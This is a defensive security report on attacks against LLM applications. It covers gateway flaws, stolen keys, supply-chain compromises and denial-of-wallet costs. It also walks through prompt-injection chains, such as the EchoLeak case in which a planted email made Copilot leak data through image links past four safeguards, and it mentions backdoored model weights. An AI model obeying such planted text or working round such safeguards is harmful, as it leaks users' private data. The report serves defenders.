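An attacker who emails the shop succeeds only if the model reads the message and follows it, but one who steals the shop's key to the model service doesn't need the model to do anything. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws that need a model to do something from ordinary flaws in the software around it, which are more common.

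Suppose the shop's assistant becomes popular. Its developers add a second provider's cheaper model for simple questions, and a downloaded model on the shop's own server for messages that contain addresses. The application now depends on all of these parts:

| Part | What it does | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | Runs a hosted model and charges for its use | Model use at the shop's expense |
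| Gateway | Sends each request to the right provider | Keys to every provider and the text of every request |
| Inference server | Loads a downloaded model and answers requests | A powerful computer and the prompts sent to it |
| Orchestration framework | Fills in templates, calls the model and runs its tool calls | Whatever the application can reach |
| Model file | Holds the numbers that make up a model | Control of the computer that loads it, or of the model's behaviour |

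The shop can inspect some of these parts but not the provider's computers. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that a business may inherit any weaknesses in its provider's monitoring, patching or access control.

Many of the confirmed attacks in 2026 involved LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets an application call more than 100 models in a single format. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments in the security company's data. Its popularity makes it a valuable target but also leads researchers to examine it closely, so a long list of reported flaws does not show that it is less secure than its competitors.

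### Stolen keys and the resale of model access

An API key is a secret string that identifies the shop to its model service. The provider bills the key's owner and may have little other information about who sent a request, so a thief's requests look like the shop's.

Keys can leak through ordinary mistakes. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, in March 2026 the gateway could copy callers' keys into its logs. This happened when a customer's guardrail, a program that checks requests, returned the whole request in its result, which the gateway then logged. Administrators could read the keys in the spending logs. In May, the company accidentally published one of its own keys in a public code repository. It removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it in October.

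Criminals use stolen keys and cloud accounts to run models at the owner's expense, which researchers call LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, has considered it a commercial trade since early 2026, when researchers described a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The criminals behind it scanned the internet for open model servers, tested what access each one gave, and resold that access through a marketplace.

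Buyers of stolen model access paid 40–60% less than the normal price, according to *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (mrdecentralize, 2026), a summary of research by Pillar Security. The victims are billed the full price for that use. The researchers recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers, so the figure measures how often criminals try to steal access, not how many companies they rob.

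A gateway can limit the loss from a stolen key. It holds the provider's key and gives each team a virtual key instead, which works only at the gateway and can have its own spending limit. A thief with one team's virtual key can then spend only that team's allowance. But the gateway stores every key, so anyone who breaks into it may get them all.

### Servers reachable without a login

Some of the servers Bizarre Bazaar's scanners looked for required no login. A developer might start an inference server for a quick test, leave authentication off because only colleagues are meant to use it, and accidentally expose it to the internet. An outsider can then use the model without stealing a key.

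A server with a login can be just as open if the code that checks the login has a flaw. In LiteLLM, the code that looked up a caller's key in the database was vulnerable to SQL injection, so a caller without a valid key could reach the database. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* (2026) cites Sysdig's finding that attacks began about 36 hours after the flaw was disclosed in a public database. The attackers targeted the tables that held virtual keys, provider credentials and configuration settings. According to a NIST record (2026), CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8 and set a May 11 deadline for action.

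CISA also confirmed attacks on a second LiteLLM flaw, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports. A feature for testing connections to MCP servers let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway's computer. This was a serious risk in a company with many users, and a separate flaw in Starlette, a web toolkit, could also let outsiders bypass the login on some installations. An administrator who read only the LiteLLM notice might have thought the attacker needed an account.

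### Three intrusions in 2026

In August, Microsoft (2026) published an investigation of attacks on three kinds of AI infrastructure. It thinks the attackers probably entered a LiteLLM gateway through the two flaws just described. They read the gateway's settings, which included model providers' keys, LiteLLM's master key, and the address and password of its database. They used that password to copy model configurations and virtual keys from the database. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, removed other criminals' miners, and left themselves a way back in.

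The second target was RAGFlow, a platform that searches documents and passes the results to a model. The attackers altered its code to send the attackers a copy of any provider's key that a user entered. They made the change in code that ran when RAGFlow started, so it could survive a restart. If an administrator had replaced the stolen keys and entered the new ones into the same installation, the attackers would have received those too. Microsoft could not tell which flaw had let the attackers run code in RAGFlow.

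In the third case, the attackers probably used a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login of Kestra, a system for automating sequences of tasks. By defining their own task, they could run commands on the computer running Kestra. They also read the settings of other programs there, which often include passwords, and installed a miner.

The miners suggest that the attackers wanted computing power as well as model access. Much of this activity resembled attacks on ordinary web servers. Microsoft noticed signs, such as tidy structure and explanatory comments, that AI might have helped write some of the attackers' programs, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote them.

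### Requests sent through a gateway

TicketOracle showed how a model could make a server fetch an address that an outsider could not reach. A gateway with a similar flaw lets the caller do this directly. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 LiteLLM flaw, a case of server-side request forgery in which the caller controlled the destination through an ordinary request parameter.

This is particularly dangerous in a gateway, which normally attaches a provider's key to each request it forwards. If an attacker can choose the destination and the gateway still attaches the key, the attacker can have the key sent to their own server. Even if the gateway doesn't attach the key, the attacker may be able to use the gateway to contact services on the company's internal network.

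An unexpected outgoing request can also be an early warning. Microsoft saw RAGFlow's server contact an address supplied by the attackers several days before they ran code on the server. As far as Microsoft could tell, the attackers stole nothing through that request, but it suggested that someone was testing what the server would do.

### Model files that run code

A model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the program objects that hold them. The software follows these instructions when it loads the file, so if an attacker wrote them, loading a downloaded model runs the attacker's code. Security engineers call this unsafe deserialisation.

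InvokeAI, an application for generating images, had a flaw of this kind that an attacker could exploit by getting someone to load a malicious model file. Ma and colleagues also cite one in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for language models. In that case, the attack happens while the file is loading, before the model processes a prompt.

The same mistake can occur wherever a program rebuilds objects from outside data. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) lists an unsafe-deserialisation flaw in vLLM, a popular inference server, among 295 security notices mentioning language-model software. Deserialisation appeared 22 times in those notices, and code injection, the most common weakness, appeared 24 times.

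Software can also be vulnerable when it saves files. Ma and colleagues cite a flaw in Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, that let a caller choose where to write a file. If an attacker can use such a flaw to replace part of the program, the server may run the attacker's version the next time it starts.

A file format that stores only numbers avoids the deserialisation problem, but someone may still have altered the numbers. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who tampers with a model's weights or its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The altered model might behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing. A digital signature can show that the file is the one its publisher released, but this helps only if the publisher is honest and nobody has broken into its systems.

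### Compromised packages

Most applications include packages written by other people, and those packages depend on further packages. The shop's developers might install a gateway with a single command and get dozens of packages they have never heard of. If an attacker has added malware to one of them, the developers install the malware along with the gateway.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had already compromised and used to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM releases. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them, and some of those keys could let the attackers publish malicious versions of other packages.

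People and automated systems downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI says they were available for two hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI removed the packages and gives the time of each step.

PyPI used the downloads to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM usually has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 over the period of the attack. The malicious downloads were about 46% of that. Most of the other installations were presumably set to a specific version, so they did not receive the new one.

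One company's automated systems may install a package thousands of times, so downloads can outnumber victims. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

After the attack, LiteLLM built a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (March 2026). On October 21, that system published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a key that the company had published in May and failed to revoke.

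The key gave access to an internal platform for coding agents. The platform held a token for GitHub, where the company stored its code, so that the agents could propose changes to it. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and had all of the owner's permissions, far more than the agents needed. The attacker took this token on October 10 and used it to steal others, including those of two engineers.

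The attacker first tried to alter the release system but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement. Normally, one engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a device in the company's office had to approve it. But that week LiteLLM had relaxed this release rule to let one engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could have removed the release rule anyway.

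The company's own system built and signed the malicious version, so the signature was genuine and checking it would not have protected anyone. PyPI removed the package after about an hour and three-quarters. By then it had about 49,000 downloads, according to Wiz figures reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

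Developers can avoid most attacks like these by waiting a few days before installing new releases. PyPI recommends enforcing the wait with a setting called a cooldown, and a three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious releases. It also recommends lock files, which record the exact versions an application uses and a fingerprint of each one. Waiting also delays security fixes. Attacks on LiteLLM's database flaw began within about 36 hours, so a company that waited three days for every update could have left its gateway open to them. PyPI therefore advises developers to let security updates through before the cooldown ends, and some update tools already do this by default.

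Using fewer packages also helps. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript and two Python packages, including the package that Mistral, a French AI company, provides for calling its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (May 2026) explains that the gateway was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs the package.

### Unbounded consumption

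An attacker without a stolen key can also cost the shop money by making the model do a lot of work through the public chat window. OWASP classes this as "unbounded consumption", which Shifat and colleagues define as uncontrolled use of a model that exhausts resources or causes financial loss.

Suppose the shop pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with any reasoning the model writes before its answer counted as output. The standing instructions, tool descriptions and customer's question come to 2,000 tokens. Each tool call and its result add 3,000 tokens to the context window, and the model writes 300 tokens each time the code calls it, unless it reasons at length.

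| Request | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple question | 1 | 2,000 | 300 | $0.01 |
| A question that triggers long reasoning | 1 | 2,000 | 20,000 | $0.31 |
| A refund like Dana's | 5 | 40,000 | 1,500 | $0.14 |
| A long series of tool calls | 20 | 610,000 | 6,000 | $1.92 |
| A series twice as long | 40 | 2,420,000 | 12,000 | $7.44 |

The input grows quickly because the code sends the whole context window again with each call. If the first call contains C tokens and each later call contains g more than the one before, then n calls use nC + gn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. If C and g are about equal, doubling the number of calls from 20 to 40 almost quadruples the input cost.

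A message that starts a series of 20 calls may be no longer than Dana's. An attacker who sent 10,000 such messages in a day, about one every nine seconds, would cost the shop $19,200. Natanzi and Tang call this kind of attack "denial of wallet". A shop that runs the model on its own server would not get that bill, but its other customers would have to wait while the server processed the attacker's requests.

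Costs can also rise without an attacker. Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed, which makes a long series of calls much cheaper than in the table. In July 2026, a change in LiteLLM stopped this discount from working properly for some users of Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. The affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The model's answers were still correct, so the only signs were the bill and the record of how often the discount applied.

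Limiting the number of messages would protect the shop poorly, because 100 messages could cost it $1 or $744. The shop would do better to limit the model calls in each task and the tokens each customer can use. It could also cap total spending, but an attacker who used up the whole allowance would make the assistant unavailable to everyone else. Separate limits for each customer would still let Dana ask about her kettle, though an attacker with many accounts could get around them.

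### From the gateway to the rest of the application

The shop's gateway handles Dana's messages, the hidden instructions, notes from memory and the results of tool calls. An intruder in the gateway could read all of them without having to extract them through the chat window. Microsoft recommends protecting gateways as carefully as a company's most sensitive password stores.

The gateway also carries the model's replies, including tool calls, back to the application. An intruder could change the order number or amount in a refund request, or add a request the model never made, and the shop's code would receive it in the right format over the usual connection. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could not prevent this, because the change would happen after it had answered. The shop's best protection would be the same refund check, written in code, that guards against a manipulated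 model.

A compromised framework is harder to contain because it runs inside the application. Shifat and colleagues cite a flaw in spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text-processing programs, that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. Code running inside the shop's application could skip the refund check and use the merchant credential directly. To prevent this, the shop would have to keep the credential and the check in a separate service that refuses invalid refunds regardless of what the application sends.

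These attacks on prompts and tool calls are possible, but Microsoft reported none in its three cases. The intruders wanted keys, data and computing power, which they could use or sell without learning how each victim's application worked.

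## How weaknesses combine into one attack

An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each step gives the attacker access, information or permission needed for the next. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a forgotten key to get into a platform for coding agents, then used a token held there to switch off a safeguard on new releases. Two flaws in the same application do not form a chain if neither helps an attacker use the other.

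Flaws that look minor separately can be serious in a chain. Suppose a security review of the shop's assistant lists three findings and gives each a low rating:

- The assistant reads email from anyone, which is what the shop wants it to do.
- The order lookup uses one account for all customers, but only the assistant can use that account.
- The chat window displays images from any website, which looks like a question of taste.

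A stranger emails the support address. When Dana asks about her kettle, the assistant opens the mailbox and reads the stranger's message along with hers. If the model follows that message, it may look up another customer's order and put an image in its reply. Dana's browser has to contact the stranger's website to load the image, and the request can carry the other customer's address. This theft requires three things: an email that influences the model, a shared account that gives access to the data, and an image that sends the data out.

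*AGATE* (2026), a proposed defence that tracks where an agent's information came from, describes compositional attacks. In these attacks, each operation can be legitimate, and the harm depends on the operations' order, their arguments and who authorised them. A monitor that judges tool calls one at a time may therefore approve every call. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that a control in one layer of an application cannot detect an attack confined to another, which is a good reason to have checks in several layers. An attack that combines weaknesses usually crosses several layers, so these checks also give the defender several places to stop it.

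Attacks usually seem to combine several weaknesses. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, writes that real incidents "rarely hinge on a single flaw" and describes five common paths. In the simplest, a user's message makes the model misuse a tool. In the others, the attack goes through outside content, through one tool that sets up the attack on another, through a poisoned document that the application retrieves later, or from one agent to the next. *SoK* also separates enablers, such as gaining permissions or a lasting foothold, from outcomes, such as theft and fraud. Enablers are easy to underrate because they may do no visible damage.

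Dehghantanha proposes measuring exposure by privilege escalation distance. An analyst draws the application as a graph and counts the links on the shortest path from untrusted input to a privileged action. For the shop, one such path runs from an email to the context window, then to a tool call, then to a refund, a distance of three. A longer distance is supposed to mean more barriers. In its basic form, though, the measure weights every link equally, so a path of five links with no checks scores as safer than a path of two links with a strong check on one.

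### Three conditions for data theft

In June 2025, Willison reduced one large class of chains to three conditions, which he called the lethal trifecta. An assistant is open to data theft if it has all of these:

- **Private data:** it can read information that the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted content:** text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- **A way out:** it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

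The shop's assistant meets the first two conditions because it can read every customer's orders and anyone can email it. It also meets the third, which is easy to overlook because none of its four tools sends a message. Willison counts anything that makes a web request, including loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, and a reply in Dana's browser can do both. The parcel tracker would add another way for data to leave, because its maker receives whatever the model puts in the arguments.

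The right defense also depends on who the attacker is. A dishonest customer using the chat window both writes the untrusted content and reads the reply, so the data can leak through ordinary text. Blocking outside images would stop the stranger in the example but not this customer. To stop the customer, the shop has to limit the private data by making the order lookup return only the logged-in customer's records. That limit alone would not stop the stranger, who could still steal Dana's own details while she used the assistant.

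Willison advises removing one of the conditions, because he doubts that any filter can recognise every attack. The assistant's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, since an assistant that cannot read private data or outside content is much less useful. Vendors have mostly fixed the thefts of this kind that researchers reported by blocking the route the data took. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT's personal accounts in June 2026, tries to prevent such thefts by limiting outgoing requests. Willison reports that OpenAI acknowledges planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. Vendors can do less for people who combine tools themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination.

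The three conditions also leave out the shop's most obvious risk, which is that a stranger could take money by getting the assistant to issue a refund, without needing to read anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that his conditions cover only data theft and welcomes a broader rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the rule requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

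The shop's assistant has all three properties. Removing the order lookup would not satisfy the rule, because the assistant would still have all three. It would still read email and issue refunds through the payment company, which is also a sensitive system.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the model follows the stranger's email 30% of the time. When it does, it retrieves another customer's record 50% of the time, and when it has a record, the data gets out 80% of the time. These figures are invented. The chance that the whole chain works is

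0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12

or 12% per attempt. If the stranger sends 20 emails and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

The table shows how much different changes would help.

| Change to the assistant | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 92% |
| The model follows half as many planted messages | 6% | 71% |
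| A filter stops 95% of hostile emails | 0.6% | 11% |
| The shop closes the only way out | 0% | 0% |

Halving the stranger's chance of success at either of the other two steps would help exactly as much as halving it at the first, so the shop can start with whichever is cheapest. The filter looks effective against 20 emails, but with 500 the stranger's overall chance is back to 95%, and sending that many costs almost nothing. This is why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

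Closing the way out reduces the chain's chance of success to zero, however many emails arrive, but only if data has no other way out. If the shop blocked outside images but missed a route that worked 2% of the time, the chain would succeed in 0.3% of attempts, with about a 6% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Such gaps are common enough to take seriously. In one product that Willison describes, the list of approved destinations still included an expired domain that anyone could buy. Even with every way out closed, the model would still follow 30% of the stranger's emails, and the next one might ask for a refund.

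Multiplying the steps' success rates works even if the steps are not independent, provided each rate comes from attempts in which the earlier steps had succeeded. If researchers test the steps separately, the product may mislead, because the same model often reads the same message at each step, and a message that persuades it at the first may well persuade it at the second. The chain would succeed as often as the first step, 30% of the time, if every attempt that passed that step also passed the other two, and it would always fail if successes at different steps never fell on the same attempt.

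Published tests show that repeated attempts are not independent either. The table compares measured success rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The tests differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

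| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rate is lower every time, though for Opus 5 the gap is small and the single-attempt figure is heavily rounded. This is probably because some targets are more vulnerable than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose half of all assistants fall to 24% of attempts and the other half never fall. The average is still 12% per attempt, but after 20 attempts the attacker has beaten only about half of the assistants, rather than the 92% expected if each one fell to 12% of attempts. Such differences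 can be wide. According to VentureBeat, the attack on Opus 4.6 that often worked through a graphical interface failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment.

Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent. Willison reports that the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, although most of those defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Defenders can learn too, and a shop that notices the first few odd emails may block the sender before the twentieth.

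### The seven-stage model

The arithmetic applies to any chain of steps. Brodt and colleagues adapted the "kill chain", a way of dividing a computer intrusion into stages, to describe the steps themselves. They call the attacks promptware, meaning text, images or sound that make an application's model behave like malware. The last column of this table shows in how many of their 36 cases they recorded each stage.

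| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile content enters the model's context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The content gets the model past its safety training or its developer's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The content makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The content survives beyond one use of the model, in memory or in a stored document | 17 |
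| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, takes money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

An attack can skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues say their model is "not a rigid taxonomy". Reconnaissance is unnecessary if the attacker already knows the application. Command and control is rare, partly because it depends on persistence, since the application has to retain something that sends it back for more instructions. It is also rare because an attacker who can run code on a computer can install ordinary malware and control that instead, which doesn't count as command and control in their model.

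### Two meanings of privilege escalation

The second stage is privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" in an unusual sense, to mean the model's willingness to do things it was trained, or instructed in its system prompt, not to do. Escalation then means overcoming a refusal, or jailbreaking. In an article for a general audience, they compare this to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's.

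In ordinary security work, and in the survey by Dehghantanha, the term means gaining permissions that the attacker was not given. Either kind can happen to the shop's assistant without the other. If a stranger's email makes the assistant look up someone's order, the stranger has gained the use of the shared account's permissions without overcoming a refusal, because looking up orders is the assistant's job. If a customer talks the assistant into swearing, the customer has overcome a refusal but gained no access.

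The difference affects where a developer looks for the fix. Better training may stop the swearing, while the order lookup needs a narrower account or an ownership check. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a critique by a researcher at a security company, mainly objects that many serious failures involve no jailbreak, so a team that treats refusals as the boundary may work on the model and leave the tools' permissions unchanged. Brodt and colleagues partly concede this, noting that entry alone may be enough if the planted text asks for something the model would do anyway.

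*When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds a third usage, "instruction privilege escalation", in which an agent's own software passes on a tool's output as if it were an instruction from the user or the system. In this report, "privilege escalation" has its ordinary meaning of gaining permissions.

### The 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues use their cases to argue that attacks have grown longer.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
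|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The paper reports "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more stages in its abstract and "at least fifteen" in its introduction, but its own list of cases contains 22. The 15 matches the count for the last period alone. The 21 may come from a passage that gives two five-stage attacks for 2024, where the list has three. "At least" makes both statements technically true, and the difference between 21 and 22 hardly matters, but a reader who saw only the introduction would think that long attacks were a minority.

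Reaching four stages may also be less demanding than it sounds. Every case includes entry and some final harm, and 33 of the 36 include privilege escalation, so an attack usually needs only one more stage to reach four. All 22 attacks with four or more stages involved persisting, spreading or both. If privilege escalation were not counted, only nine cases would still have at least four stages.

That sensitivity matters because some of the classifications are debatable. For two enterprise assistants, the privilege escalation entry describes the application automatically retrieving the planted text, which seems to belong under initial access. For a coding assistant, the same entry describes getting past an approval step in the software. Persistence is also hard to define. A hostile email often counts as persistent because it stays in the mailbox, while a hostile web page usually does not, although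 it may stay online for years. Kodem asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and on these examples they might well not.

Kodem was responding to an earlier version of Brodt and colleagues' paper, which listed five stages. The version dated February 10, 2026 lists seven, including reconnaissance, which Kodem had said was missing. But Kodem meant the attacker's choice of a target before the attack, whereas the new stage covers information gathered through planted text after that text enters the system.

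The growth over time is weaker evidence than it looks. The increase from 7 of 12 cases to 15 of 21 is small enough to be due to chance, and only three cases are from 2023. The longest attacks have not grown since March 2024, when an experimental email worm reached five stages. The paper's sample also consists of prominent cases, and what counts as prominent changes. A one-step leak was news in 2023, but by 2025 a researcher probably needed something more elaborate to attract attention. The average number of stages could therefore rise even if criminals had not changed their methods.

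Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have reasons to complete a long chain, whereas a thief can stop once they have the data or money. The attack that emptied Freysa's fund has only three stages in this classification. The dataset is good evidence that long chains are possible against real products, but it cannot show how often criminals use them. Kodem adds that some entries rest on news reports or blog posts, and that the dataset does not distinguish these from entries with stronger evidence.

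"Malware" may be the wrong comparison, because planted text contains no program that runs by itself. The text may fail to take effect the next time the application retrieves it, it can spread only where applications pass text to one another, and it can do only as much harm as the application's permissions allow. The comparison does make security teams think about what happens after entry, and Kodem agrees that this is better than treating prompt injection as the whole problem. But a team that thinks of planted text as malware may spend its effort on detecting hostile text, when a narrower credential would have made the same text harmless. Kodem has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells software that restricts what agents can do, but the example of the shop's shared account supports it.

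In practice, the two sides give similar advice. Brodt and colleagues also tell defenders to assume that hostile text will get in, and to focus on stopping it from persisting, spreading or triggering serious actions.

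## Documented attack chains

The theft from the shop's assistant is invented, but researchers have demonstrated very similar thefts on products that large companies use every day. Their accounts trace where an outsider's text entered, which part of the system trusted it, whose permissions the attack used and how the data left. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, so they have a reason to make their findings sound alarming, but in the Copilot and Agentforce cases, at least, the vendors accepted the findings and made fixes.

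### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and passes relevant items to a model. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone outside can send an employee an email, which Copilot may later retrieve.

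*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, used an email to extract private data through Copilot. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee who received it did not have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Copilot's answer then contained an image whose address included private information, and the employee's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image.

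Microsoft had anticipated much of this. Four safeguards stood in the way, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | Keeping planted instructions away from the model | It took the email for an ordinary message to an employee |
| Filter on Copilot's answers | Removing links and images that point outside the organisation | It did not recognise every way of writing them |
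| List of approved image sources | Stopping the browser from contacting unknown sites | An approved Teams service would fetch content from other sites |
| References to sources | Showing the employee which items an answer drew on | The model left the email out |

The third failure would have been easy to miss in a review. A website can give the browser a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which its pages may load images and other material. Copilot's list had about 30 entries, and several covered every address under a domain. Loading an image from a Microsoft address is safe only if the service there does not forward requests to someone else. Ravia's team first found a SharePoint service that did this, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation, whereas the Teams service required no action from the employee.

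The attack used the employee's own permissions, so Copilot broke no access rule when it read the files. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Copilot gives each employee access only to their own data, though this can include sensitive material. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to an ordinary program getting a more privileged one to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

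Ravia's team could steal anything in Copilot's context window, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved for it. This was less than everything the employee could open, and what the team could take depended partly on what the employee had asked about.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them in May and published its notice on June 11. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before the repair, as far as Ravia knew, no setting available to an administrator would have prevented the attack. Microsoft reportedly added options afterwards to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. An employee who uses them may miss useful information from customers and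 suppliers.

Reddy and Gujral also tabulate which defences would have stopped each step. They refer at one point to "our tests" but say elsewhere they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as informed opinion.

### Disputes over EchoLeak's severity and novelty

The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists two severity scores out of ten. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both rated the attack as easy to carry out, requiring no account, and having serious consequences for confidentiality.

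The two severity scores differ on two points. Microsoft judged that an attacker could also alter some information, and that the damage extended beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw. Under the standard scoring formula, the second judgement alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the first brings it to 9.3. The second judgement depends on whether an analyst treats Copilot and the files it may read as separate systems or as a single system, in which case the leak stays within it. The scoring system predates assistants of this kind, and it is hard to say that either reading is wrong. The disagreement had little practical effect here because customers had no update to prioritise.

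The same record includes an automated forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In mid-November 2026, the forecast for EchoLeak was still about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of listed flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. A company that ranked its risks by this figure would give high priority to a flaw that could no longer affect it.

Researchers also disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral's title calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" can refer only to the product, because they report no evidence of an attack on a real victim. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article of the same name, Willison (2025) considers it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI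 agents, traces data theft through displayed images to Johann Rehberger's June 2023 demonstration on Microsoft's Bing. It adds that its own chief technology officer showed a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot at a conference in 2024.

Ravia's claim is narrower than his title. He writes that earlier attacks either relied on a user pointing the assistant at hostile content or tightly limited what an attacker could steal, while EchoLeak did neither. Zenity, which competes with Ravia's company for customers, would presumably dispute even this, though who was first matters less to Copilot users than to the two companies.

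Microsoft's 2026 notice *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in almost the same words as the first, as a command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. Microsoft again said that it had fully dealt with the problem and that users did not need to do anything. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, by the research group that found EchoLeak, reported three more zero-click chains in Copilot that again used emails to steal data. Microsoft could fix each chain that researchers reported, but Copilot still had to read email from strangers alongside private files.

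### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform is for building AI agents that work with those records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a form on their public website where potential buyers can request a call or a quote. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves each submission as a new record, called a lead, so anyone who can open the website can write to that company's customer database.

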